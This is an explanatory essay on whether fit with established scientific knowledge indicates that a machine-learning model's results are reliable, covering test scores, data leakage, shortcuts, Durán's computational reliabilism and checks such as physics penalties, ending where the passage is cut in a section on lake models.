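# Fit with established knowledge as a sign that a machine-learning result in science is reliable

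## What a test score shows about a scientific model, and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples. Scientists use such models to predict protein shapes, forecast the weather, flag toxic chemicals and estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant. They usually judge whether a model works by its score on test data, but a model can score well and still produce scientifically worthless results. Philosophers and scientists have therefore looked for further reliability indicators, which are observable facts about a model, how it was made or how it is used that give reason to think its outputs are mostly right. One candidate is knowledge-based integration, which means connecting a model or its outputs to a field's established theories, concepts and findings. For instance, a physicist might build the conservation of energy into a model,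 or a chemist might compare a model's predictions with known reaction mechanisms. How much this adds to the evidence for a model's reliability depends on how much a test score already establishes.

### Training and testing

To build a model that sorts chemicals into toxic and harmless, for example, researchers collect chemicals whose toxicity laboratories have already measured, and describe each one by a list of numbers, such as its weight and solubility. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the measured answers as closely as possible. A close match on these chemicals is little evidence that the model will sort new ones correctly, because a flexible enough model can fit anything. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a deep neural network (a very flexible model with many layers of parameters)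 will fit pure noise closely and then fail on new data, a problem called overfitting.

To guard against it, researchers set some of the chemicals aside before training, as held-out data. After training, they run the model on these chemicals and compare its outputs with the measured answers, a procedure known as statistical validation. If the researchers look at the score, adjust the model and test again, the test data have begun to influence the model, and the score will tend to overstate its accuracy. Grote and colleagues stress that the simple statistical guarantee strictly covers only a single use of the test set.

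When there are few examples, holding some out for testing can leave too few for training. Cross-validation addresses this by rotating the test set. Researchers divide the data into, for example, ten equal parts, train the model ten times with a different part left out each time, test each version on the part it lacked, and average the ten results. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, this average is a better estimate of how the training method performs on average over many datasets of the same size than of how the one finished model will perform. The usual margins of error can also be too small, because every example is used for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time.

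There are several kinds of test score. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. It depends on a threshold, because most models of this sort output a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the value above which a chemical counts as toxic. The area under the ROC curve (AUC; ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic") doesn't depend on that choice. The curve plots the share of toxic chemicals that the model correctly flags against the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic chemical a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks them no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every toxic chemical above every harmless one.

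An AUC of 0.95 means that, in 95 percent of pairs of one toxic and one harmless chemical, the model gives the toxic one the higher number. People often misread it as "95 percent correct". Suppose the test set has four toxic chemicals, with outputs of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, and five harmless ones, with outputs of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The toxic chemical has the higher number in 19 of the 20 pairs (the exception is 0.20 against 0.25), so the AUC is 0.95. With the threshold at 0.5, however, the model labels all nine chemicals harmless and gets five right, an accuracy of 56 percent. Even the best threshold gets only eight right, or 89 percent. Accuracy can also be higher than AUC. If only 5 chemicals in 100 are toxic, a model that gives every chemical the same low number has an accuracy of 95 percent but an AUC of 0.5, because each tied pair counts as half.

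AUC depends only on the order of a model's outputs, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then come near the 10 percent risk at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

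### What a held-out score supports

A held-out score estimates a model's expected error, which is its average error over an endless supply of new cases from some source. Researchers can measure only the average error on a finite test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for inferring the expected error from the test error: the test data are independent of the model, the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

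When these conditions hold, the margin of error is easy to calculate. Suppose the model classifies 950 of 1,000 held-out chemicals correctly. The estimated accuracy is 0.95, and its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.0069. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 93.6 to 96.4 percent. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh test sets, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. With 95 correct out of 100, the interval would run from about 90.7 to 99.3 percent.

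So the 950 correct answers support the claim that this model will be right about 95 percent of the time, give or take 1.5 percentage points, on new chemicals from the same source. That estimate is valuable, and it holds whether or not anyone understands the model.

The estimate carries over to future cases only if they come from the same source as the test cases, meaning that they follow the same distribution. A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of case occurs and how its features relate to the right answer. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the sampling assumption "is not directly testable". Researchers can compare old inputs with new ones, and a clear difference would count against the assumption. Similar inputs would not prove it, because the link between inputs and answers can change while the inputs look the same. Future cases are also not yet available to compare.

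Anyone who relies on the score for new cases therefore needs some other reason to expect them to resemble the old ones. For the toxicity model, the reasons might be that the new chemicals belong to the same families, that members of a family tend to harm the body through the same mechanism, and that the laboratory still measures toxicity in the same way. These claims about chemistry and biology are part of background knowledge, which consists of the theories, findings and standards that a field accepts at a given time, some of which may be wrong. Scorzato (2024) makes the general version of this argument in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. Statistical methods can handle statistical errors, whose distribution is known. Systematic errors, such as those from a distorted instrument or a lopsided selection of data, can be estimated only by adding assumptions that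 no amount of data fully justifies, so statistical validation depends on domain knowledge from the start. The same is true of traditional science, where Newton's laws passed tests for over two centuries before physicists found where they fail.

Small departures from the assumption can matter. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, long used as the standard test of image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt it, imitating the original method of collection, and ran well-known models on the new photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were collected, rather than to years of tuning models to the old test set, because newer models dropped less.

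### Flaws that the test data share

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data the model is later used on. For example, ecologists might train a model to estimate the amount of algae in lakes from satellite images of six wet summers. They hold out a random fifth of the images for testing, and the model does well on them. Then a drought makes the shallow water muddy, and the model gives high algae estimates for lakes that have hardly any. No random fifth of the images could have revealed this weakness, because all of them came from wet summers.

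The problem is also hard to notice afterwards. According to Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, the true answers are often missing or late once a model is in use, so its operators commonly watch for changes in the inputs instead. Such changes do not show what has happened to the model's accuracy, and they may come from a fault in the software that prepares the data rather than from a change in the world.

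Even when nothing has shifted, a model can be unreliable because it uses a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but has nothing to do with the thing studied. Imagine a model trained to tell two species of bacteria apart in microscope photographs. One laboratory, whose microscope has a yellowish lamp, supplied 98 percent of the photographs of species A. Another, with a white lamp, supplied 98 percent of those of species B. A model that responds only to the colour of the light will be right on about 98 percent of both the training photographs and any random held-out sample. Testing it on ten thousand more photographs from the same mix would only shrink the margin of error around 98 percent. In a third laboratory, where all the lamps are white, the model would label everything species B and be right half the time if the two species are equally common there.

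Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the general point that randomly splitting one dataset can preserve the same artefact in both halves. The held-out score correctly estimates performance where lamps and species go together, but the biologists care about performance where they don't. Statistics alone cannot identify which patterns are shortcuts, because a pattern can be useful without being causal. As Mukundan and colleagues observe, a symptom does not cause a disease but is still a good basis for diagnosing it. Recognising that the lamp is a shortcut takes some knowledge of bacteria and microscopes, and the judgement can be hard where a field's causal knowledge is incomplete.

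Data leakage occurs when a flaw in how researchers prepared the data gives the model information about the answer. Suppose chemists build a model to predict melting points from a database that lists many compounds twice, under different names. A random split puts one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. A model that has only memorized the training answers will then do very well on the test but badly on new compounds. Leakage can also come from an input that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Removing duplicates is mostly routine, but Kapoor and Narayanan say that deciding whether an input is legitimate requires domain knowledge. They did not try to divide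 this kind of leakage any further because the decision depends so much on the problem.

Leakage is common. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 fields that had found it in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, a later version of their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts can't be used to estimate how often leakage occurs, because nobody drew a random sample of papers. They are also probably too low, because most of the reviewers read only the articles, not the code. Leakage can greatly affect a paper's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers in which complex models had predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models no longer performed better.

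Further statistical testing can catch some of these problems. Medical researchers distinguish internal validation, on data from the same population as the training data, from external validation, on people from another place, time or setting. Photographs from the third laboratory would have revealed the problem with the lamp, and images from a dry summer would have revealed the problem with mud. But an external test reveals such a flaw only if the new data lack the misleading pattern. If every laboratory in the country photographed species A under yellow lamps, testing the model at ten more of them would not reveal the problem. Researchers have to suspect the lamp or the weather to know which external data to look for.

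There is a further gap when scientists treat an output as a measurement or an explanation. Health officials who record 1,000 cases of a disease may be looking at 10,000 infections of which they detect a tenth, or at 2,000 of which they detect half. A model can predict the recorded count perfectly under either account. More records of the same kind will not settle which is true, though a survey that tests a random sample of people might. Models with similar scores can thus differ in what they measure, as Žliobaitė (2026) argues in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*

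### Opacity and justified belief

Scientists could look for such flaws in a simple model by reading it. They would immediately suspect a formula that gave great weight to the colour of the light. But modern neural networks have millions to trillions of parameters, and nobody can follow how all of them combine to produce an output. Philosophers call a model opaque when people cannot know all the steps that matter to its output. Some software is designed to explain what a network responds to, but Grote and colleagues cite evidence that the leading methods can be wrong, can disagree with each other and can be deliberately fooled.

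Opacity does little harm where somebody checks each result independently. If a model suggests a hundred candidate drugs and a laboratory tests them all, the justification comes from the laboratory's tests. Opacity matters more where no such check is practical, or where the model's output is itself the scientific finding. Scorzato concludes that statistical analysis alone cannot determine how reliable such a model is, and that a plausible assessment requires the model to be interpretable. Others think outside evidence can be enough, drawing on a theory of what makes any belief justified.

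That theory is process reliabilism, developed mainly by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In the simple form that Beddor (2026) gives in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs, as good eyesight does and wishful thinking does not. The believer need not know how the process works, so the theory appeals to people who want to justify the use of opaque models. One of them, Juan Durán, applies it to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. A well-known objection is that a clairvoyant's hunches might always be right even though the clairvoyant has no evidence that they are. Many philosophers deny that such beliefs are justified, which suggests that believers also need some sign of reliability. Reliabilists must also decide over which range of cases to count the true beliefs.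 Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, notes that practically every machine-learning model is unreliable over all possible inputs, most of which are nonsense, and that an average over normal inputs can also mislead. One system that inferred gender from photographs of faces was right about 99 percent of the time for white men and 65 percent of the time for the group on which it did worst. Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one in question and over outputs with similar content. For a chemist with a new compound, the model's accuracy on similar compounds would then matter more than its overall accuracy of 95 percent, and the chemist would need knowledge of chemistry to decide which compounds are similar.

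## What it means for a model or its output to be integrated with established knowledge

With computational reliabilism, Juan Durán applies process reliabilism to algorithms and tries to name the signs of reliability that the clairvoyant lacks. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, and for that its makers must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with a range of reliability indicators. Durán counts an output as true if it is accurate enough for its purpose, so a forecast of 21 degrees can count as true on a day that reaches 21.4.

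Durán uses "most of the time" to mean that the system would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A model can therefore be reliable before it has a track record, or unreliable despite a lucky one. The main rival view is that justified belief in an output requires transparency, meaning that people can see how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán responds by comparing algorithms to microscopes. Biologists trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, because the biologists know how to use it, and because other biologists can judge what they report seeing.

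Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One is technical performance, which covers test scores and error rates from statistical validation, tolerance to changed conditions, and the past record of the methods used. Durán's main example, the drug-discovery system BenevolentAI, uses a procedure called best-first search, which explores the most promising link in a network before the others. The procedure's success in earlier searches of the same kind counts towards BenevolentAI's reliability. Durán also treats poor testing as an indicator of unreliability, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses after engineers failed to test its software properly.

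Another type is computer-based scientific practice, meaning how well scientific concepts, models and laws are built into the algorithm. Durán places two indicators here, expert knowledge and knowledge-based integration. Expert knowledge is the skill of the people involved, such as biologists who advise on a protein model but cannot read its code. This expertise can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well on the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched what local clinicians thought best. Knowledge-based integration concerns the scientific content of the model, which even a team of excellent chemists can leave out.

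The remaining type is what Durán calls the social construction of reliability. Scientists try to replicate results, argue about them, and accept or reject them. Durán means that a scientific community has to settle how much evidence is enough and which errors it can tolerate, not that a model becomes reliable because people agree that it is.

### Built-in knowledge and output checks

Durán thinks knowledge-based integration matters because scientific claims support one another and scientists do not accept them one at a time. He calls an algorithm that has no connection with these claims "just a bunch of data analysis", and thinks it unlikely to deserve scientific credit however accurately it predicts. His standard example is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals without drawing on any theory of crime. In an unpublished manuscript from 2023, Durán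 (*Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*) grants that much good science depends on plain classification and clustering, but he thinks it is a mistake to take the results at face value.

An output can be integrated with established knowledge in two ways. The first is built-in knowledge, where all or part of the algorithm implements accepted models, theories, principles or categories. The second is an output check, where the relevant scientists assess the output against what their field accepts.

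BenevolentAI built established knowledge into its system as a knowledge graph, a network of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases drawn from research papers and biomedical databases. In 2020 Peter Richardson's team used the graph to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19 and identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The team could see from the graph that baricitinib blocks AAK1, a protein that helps the virus enter cells, and binds to GAK, another protein that matters for infection. The drug also blocks JAK1 and JAK2, which pass on signals that drive inflammation. The team found reasons in the same graph to rank other drugs lower.

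Durán then imagines a twin, BenevolentAI*, that proposes the same drug from data analysis alone. It might, for instance, have found a pattern in hospital records and contain nothing about proteins or viruses. Durán argues that researchers should not accept its proposal until they have connected it with what they know about COVID-19 and run clinical trials. In the manuscript, Durán adds that they could later find that the proposal agrees with what biologists know about AAK1 and the JAK proteins. The twin's output would then have the same biological support as the original's, but researchers would have supplied that support after the twin proposed the drug.

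This difference affects what each route can justify. Built-in knowledge is part of the system, so it bears on every output, including those nobody will ever check, while an output check bears on only one. Durán says that with the twin, reliability shifts from the algorithm to the person who reinterprets its results. A successful check may justify belief in baricitinib while giving little reason to believe the twin's next proposal. Only a long run of checks would provide much evidence about the twin itself.

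The thought experiment has weaknesses as an argument for integration. Durán gives no success rates. If the twin's proposals turned out to be right as often as BenevolentAI's, the two would be equally reliable by his own definition, and the twin's disadvantage could only lie in what researchers have reason to believe before they know the rates. The two also differ in more than integration, since Durán credits BenevolentAI's advantage partly to its history of successful methods and the competence of its experts. And because BenevolentAI got its biology from published papers, its proposal's agreement with them is not very surprising. The same agreement would be more surprising, and therefore stronger evidence, in a twin that had never had access to the papers.

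### How the account changed

Durán traces computational reliabilism back to his work on computer simulations in 2013. He and Nico Formanek developed it further in a joint paper in 2018. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four sources of reliability that the two gave there:

- verification and validation, which test whether the software computes what it should and whether its results match the world;
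- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge.

Fit with established knowledge is not on the list, probably because many scientific simulations already start from accepted theory. A climate simulation, for example, is connected with physics from the start because it solves equations for the motion of air and water. A neural network trained on weather records has no such connection unless someone builds it in.

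By the 2023 manuscript, Durán had turned to machine learning and grouped the indicators under three headings, with knowledge-based integration under scientific practice. He included both routes in this indicator, joined by "or". He also described reliability as the frequency with which outputs have scientific value. In a preprint of the later chapter, *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), he described it as the propensity to give true outputs, but still asked whether the "algorithm" was reliable. The published chapter replaces "algorithm" with "algorithmic system", which includes the people and practices around the code.

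The most important change for integration concerns where the output check belongs. In the published chapter, Durán joins the two routes with "and/or" and discusses the check mostly under social construction, where he lists checks on an output's coherence with accepted scientific beliefs alongside debates about replication. He also argues that good performance and built-in knowledge are not enough even together, because scientists must still check whether the output is consistent with the larger body of knowledge. If he is right, "and/or" is too permissive, because a model with built-in knowledge needs the output check as well.

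A model's output is integrated with established knowledge if it agrees with the existing evidence, whether or not scientists endorse it. For baricitinib, this means that the drug's effect on AAK1 agrees with the evidence about how the virus enters cells. Virologists' endorsement doesn't settle this, because they may accept a drug for bad reasons or reject one that fits the evidence. People still have to make the comparison, and they often disagree about the result, but in practice the scientists' verdict is often the best available guide to whether an output fits the evidence.

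### Whether integration is necessary

Two of Durán's claims are hard to reconcile. He calls expert knowledge and knowledge-based integration "necessary but not sufficient" for reliability, which means that a system that lacks either one is not reliable at all. But he also says that indicators come in degrees, that the same indicator does not apply equally to all algorithms, and that none has an all-or-nothing power to confer reliability.

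He could reply that a reliable system needs some indicator of this type, but no particular one. Every reliable system would then need some connection with scientific practice, whether through experts or through theories. This is consistent, but it makes the requirement very easy to meet. Practically every scientific model would pass, because somebody with relevant expertise chose its data and settings. Knowledge-based integration in particular would not be necessary.

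Or he could say that a minimum degree of integration is necessary. He would then have to call the twin unreliable, but he says only that it is at a "justificatory disadvantage" and that systems like it are less likely to be reliable. He also accepts that plain data analysis sometimes gives valuable insight, provided that researchers can relate it to a larger body of knowledge. People talk this way about evidence, which can be strong or weak, rather than about necessary conditions.

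The trouble comes from Durán's definition of a reliable system, which is based on the system's share of true outputs but also requires that its makers followed the indicators. A model that contained no theory but was right 99 percent of the time over the whole range of cases would meet the first standard whether or not its makers had followed the indicators.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point to a better answer in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They discuss a different indicator, complementarity, which is present when a person and an AI system together predict better than either does alone. They conclude that complementarity is not necessary for reliability. No team can beat a perfect AI system, yet a person who simply follows one is relying on a reliable process. Complementarity is therefore "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning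 that it strengthens the case for reliability without being part of what reliability is.

The same reasoning applies to integration. A model could predict well in a young field that has no accepted theory to build into the model and little to check its outputs against. That model would be reliable without being integrated. Durán would do better to drop "necessary" and say that missing integration is a reason for doubt, and that how strong a reason depends on what else is known about the model.

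### Grades of integration

If integration is evidence, its degree matters. Durán gives no scale, but at least four grades are worth distinguishing, because some rule out much more than others.

In the weakest form of integration, nothing in the model or its output conflicts with what the field accepts. This is weaker evidence of reliability when the field knows less. If virologists know almost nothing about a newly discovered virus, claims that aspirin or vinegar stops it would both be consistent with what they know.

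A model has shared concepts with a field if its categories are the field's own and have the same meaning. Matching the meaning can be hard, and Durán gives the example of health. If a programmer defines a healthy person as one whose measurements fall within the normal statistical range, the software applies that definition to everybody in the database. But some accounts of health depend on the values of a person or community, and a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful may count anyone who has had one as unhealthy. Shared concepts make it possible to compare a model's outputs with existing findings, but the outputs can still be wrong. For example, a model in which "protein" and "virus" mean what they mean to biologists can still link a protein to the wrong virus.

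The next grade is a known mechanism, a chain of causes that the field already accepts and that would produce the predicted result. Baricitinib had such a mechanism. A mechanism is more informative than shared vocabulary because it consists of separate claims that scientists can test, such as whether the drug binds to GAK at the dose that patients take. But it usually doesn't show the overall balance of effects. Durán recounts that in 2020 Favalli and colleagues objected to baricitinib on the basis of the same proteins. Blocking JAK1 and JAK2 also weakens the body's response to interferon, one of its main defences against viruses, and could expose patients to infections such as shingles. One accepted mechanism therefore gave reason to expect both a benefit and a harm. Richardson's team agreed that patients with weakened immune systems should not have the drug. Only clinical trials could show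 how it affected other patients.

The strongest grade is derivation from theory, when the output, or some feature of it, follows from accepted laws. Suppose a model predicts the motion of a 1-kilogram weight on a spring whose stiffness is 4 newtons per metre. Somebody pulls the weight 0.5 metres from its resting point and lets go. If friction is negligible, the total energy stays constant:

½mv² + ½kx² = ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 joules,

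where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness and x the distance from the resting point. At 0.3 metres the spring holds ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 joules. The other 0.32 joules must be energy of motion, so the speed has to be 0.8 metres per second. If the model gives 1.1, either the model is wrong or something has added energy.

Even here, conservation of energy determines the weight's speed at a given position but not when it gets there. It also may not apply. With a lot of friction, the true speed would be below 0.8, and a model that always conserved energy would be wrong. Where accepted theory determines the whole output, scientists have little need for a machine-learning model, except to get the answer faster. The strongest grade is therefore mostly available for features of an output, such as its energy, in problems where the rest of the output has to come from data.

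All four grades measure closeness to what a field accepts, which may be false. Durán cites Ptolemy's astronomy as a case of accurate prediction from a mistaken picture of the planets. Yet Ptolemy's system was integrated with the physics of its time. It placed the Earth at rest in the centre, which suited the view that heavy things naturally move towards the centre of the universe. Judged against that physics, the idea that the Earth moves failed the output check.

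### How an indicator could support an output

An indicator is a fact about a model or about how people made and used it, but the belief that needs support may be about a drug or a planet. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, counts the step from indicator to belief among three major challenges to Durán's view. The difficulty is explaining how an indicator transfers warrant, which is whatever makes a belief justified, to an output. Suppose that outstanding biochemists helped to design a model. Their talent is no evidence that baricitinib works unless something connects it with that result. Durán expressly leaves aside how indicators transfer warrant and relies on an analogy with familiar cases such as the microscope. But the connection is well understood for the microscope, because optics explains why a well-made lens gives a faithful image.

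Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, consider their account compatible with Durán's, but they think he puts too little weight on how indicators confer reliability. They draw on medicine, where, as the philosopher Alex John London has argued, trials can establish that a drug works before anyone can explain why. Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish positive from negative mechanisms. A positive mechanism gives reason to believe that a system tends to produce adequate outputs. For instance, data from many hospitals make it more likely that a model has learned stable patterns rather than the quirks of one hospital. A negative mechanism gives reason to believe that the system avoids a known kind of failure. This shows that the system is more reliable than it would otherwise have been, but not that it is reliable.

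They treat knowledge-based integration as a negative mechanism, meaning that it removes a source of failure. Their explanation separates what a tool does from what people use it for. An electric screwdriver turns screws, and its owner may use it to hang a painting. Similarly, a model classifies images, and doctors may use it to make a diagnosis. If the intended use conflicts with what the field knows, even excellent classifications will mislead, as they did with the photographs of supposed criminals. Checking the use against the field's theories removes this problem.

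This answers Alvarado's question, but only for the weaker grades of integration. A law can remove a failure and also give a positive reason to believe the output. In the spring example, conservation of energy fixes the speed once the position is right. It is also clear how the law supports the output, because the law is about the spring itself. The connection is much looser when all we know is that the model uses the field's vocabulary.

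Alvarado's second challenge is that the inner features of a computational tool may be essential to its reliability. Durán describes his indicators as external to the algorithm, so that nobody has to look inside. But built-in knowledge is hard to treat as external, because somebody has to know how BenevolentAI is designed to learn that it contains links between drugs and proteins. Durán can reply that knowing a tool's design is different from following its computation, just as a driver can know that a car has anti-lock brakes without tracing the signals from the sensors.

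Schmidt and Blatt end up close to this position. They want independent certifiers to examine systems on behalf of people who can't do so themselves, and to receive what they call a construction model. It would list a system's main parts, how they work together, which problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that computational reliabilism cannot avoid every question of transparency. Even a construction model would not settle whether a system is integrated with established knowledge, because it would show what knowledge the developers put in but not whether the trained model relies on it. A network that receives each drug's target proteins among a thousand other inputs may give them almost no weight.

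### Users and stakes

Someone has to read a model's output and draw a conclusion before it leads to a belief, and Schmidt and Blatt argue that this step is part of the process whose reliability matters. Their example is a rescue robot that police officers can send into a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may show the label "door, 100%". A novice will conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation on the assumption that the radiation comes from solid objects, which may be false in a contaminated laboratory. Reliability therefore depends on who uses the system, since an officer who knows about this assumption can form true beliefs from the same map that leads another officer to false ones.

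The same is true of checking an output. Only someone who knew what the JAK proteins do besides driving inflammation could see that baricitinib might weaken a patient's defences. A reader who knew only about inflammation would have thought the drug fit perfectly.

Durán can accommodate much of this. His *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies to other critics that the process includes the wider setting in which people design, use and maintain an algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt complain that he does not work out what follows. Ferrario and colleagues go further and treat a person and an AI system that work together by a fixed procedure as a single process. They hold that a patient is justified in accepting the joint prediction if and only if that collaboration is reliable.

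Adding a knowledgeable person does not necessarily make the process better. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that covers more than 100 studies. Teams of people and AI systems often did better than people alone, but on average they did not beat the better of the two working alone, and in prediction tasks they did worse. The meta-analysis looked at collaboration in general, so it is only indirect evidence about checking outputs against domain knowledge. Still, it is a reason to measure what an expert's review contributes instead of assuming that it helps.

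Schmidt and Blatt also object that Durán does not say how often a system must be right to count as reliable. They think the answer depends on the stakes, and borrow a well-known example from the theory of knowledge. A woman sees a long queue at her bank on a Friday and decides to pay in her cheque on Saturday, because she remembers that the bank opens then. If a mistake would cost her a small fine, most people would say she knows the bank will be open, but if a mistake would be disastrous, many would say she doesn't know until she has checked. The view that practical stakes affect knowledge in this way is called pragmatic encroachment, and it is controversial. Applied to algorithms, it means that higher stakes require both a higher rate of true beliefs and better reasons.

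One can accept the practical advice without the theory. Reliability can still mean how often a model is right, and the rate people should demand before acting can depend on the stakes. A model that is right 95 percent of the time may be good enough for choosing which chemicals to test first but far too poor for declaring a room free of radiation. The degree of integration people should demand also depends on the stakes. A plausible mechanism was a good reason to start testing baricitinib, but not to give it to every patient.

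### Rare but grave errors

In a 2020 lecture, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one egregious error can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if such errors are so rare that they hardly change its success rate. He called them statistically insignificant but serious errors. Durán's example is the guidance software on the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was still reliable by its success rate even after it caused the loss of the rocket. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About 37 seconds after launch, the software had to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than 32,767, the maximum for such an integer. The rocket swerved off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

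Durán accepts that this is a serious challenge, but replies that people should find out which indicator failed before they give up on the algorithm. They should first ask whether the error was random, like a passing hardware fault, by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same grave error returns, chance is no longer a believable explanation; otherwise, they may attribute the error to chance.

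For systematic errors, Durán's advice depends on what was wrong with the indicator:

- It may be inadequate, meaning that it holds only under certain conditions. Face recognition that worked on bare faces began to fail when people put on masks. Users should then suspend their judgement until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the method.
- It may be incorrect, as when researchers take a test score as proof that a model has captured the nature of crime. Users must replace it once a better indicator is available.
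- It may be missing. NarxCare, an American system that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had thought to check for that. Here Durán gives the last word to the relevant community, such as doctors who compare the flag with the patient's history. He would reserve this for critical cases, since checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the algorithm.

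These rules are for revising a belief after an error, and they would not have saved the rocket. Durán acknowledges that his subject is when belief in an algorithm is justified, not how to design a safer one. The advice to run the algorithm again also achieves little with most software. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat every mistake that comes from its code or training, so rerunning it detects little more than hardware faults.

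Anyone can make an algorithm look reliable by excluding the cases in which it failed. Durán considers BenevolentAI still reliable for all patients except those with weakened immune systems, and an exception like this needs a reason, preferably one that people had before the failure. Built-in knowledge can provide it. Baricitinib interferes with interferon, so a doctor could work out that patients with already weak immune systems are the ones to worry about before treating any of them. The twin's users would have no such warning unless its records happened to include enough of these patients.

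## How the fit with established knowledge is checked

A model can score well on test data while breaking a law that everyone in the field accepts. In an artificial experiment in *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same record of a river's daily flow. One model conserved water. The other lost 15 percent of the water that entered it, without recording the loss. On a standard score, where 1 means a perfect match with the measured flow and 0 means no better than always predicting the average, the first model got 0.97 and the second 0.93. Both are well above 0.75, the threshold for "very good" in a widely used guideline. Adding up the water reveals the loss, which the score does not show.

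Checks of this kind can look at how developers built a model, at what it outputs, or at which inputs it relies on.

### Listing the built-in knowledge and taking it out

The easiest check is to list the knowledge that went into the model. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, put this first among 16 recommendations to developers. For a model that predicts the temperature of a lake at different depths, knowledge could enter in four places:

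- the inputs, if developers supply the output of a physical simulator along with the weather;
- the structure, if they wire the network so that the predicted density of the water can never fall with depth;
- the training objective, if they penalize predictions that break a law;
- the data, if they train the model on simulated lakes that obey the laws.

To test whether the established knowledge built into a model affects what it learns, researchers can remove that knowledge, train the model again and compare the results.

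When researchers test whether built-in knowledge helps a model by replacing that knowledge, the choice of replacement matters. Some biomedical networks have connections that follow biological pathways, which are groups of genes and proteins known to act together in a cell. These networks lack most possible connections, and having few connections can itself help a network learn. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) therefore compared several of these networks with versions that had equally few connections, placed at random. The random versions did as well as the originals, and in three cases significantly better. If the comparison had been with fully connected networks, any advantage of the originals might have looked like a benefit of the biology.

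The same problem affects a removal test on LakeFM, a general-purpose lake model (Neog, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026). When the model was trained without simulated lakes, it did much worse on lakes it had not seen before. The simulations contain a lot of physics, but there were also more than a thousand of them, so the model may have done worse just because it had less training data.

A removal test can also make useful knowledge look useless. If the test data resemble the training data, a model may do just as well without a conservation law that would matter only in a flood larger than any on record.

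### A physics penalty and a lake

With a physics penalty, training minimizes a sum of two terms instead of the prediction error alone:

total loss = prediction error + λ × size of the violation,

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. If λ is zero, the law has no effect on training. If λ is very large, the model may obey the law at the expense of accuracy. Computing the violation takes no measurements, so developers can also apply the penalty to days and depths for which nobody recorded a temperature.

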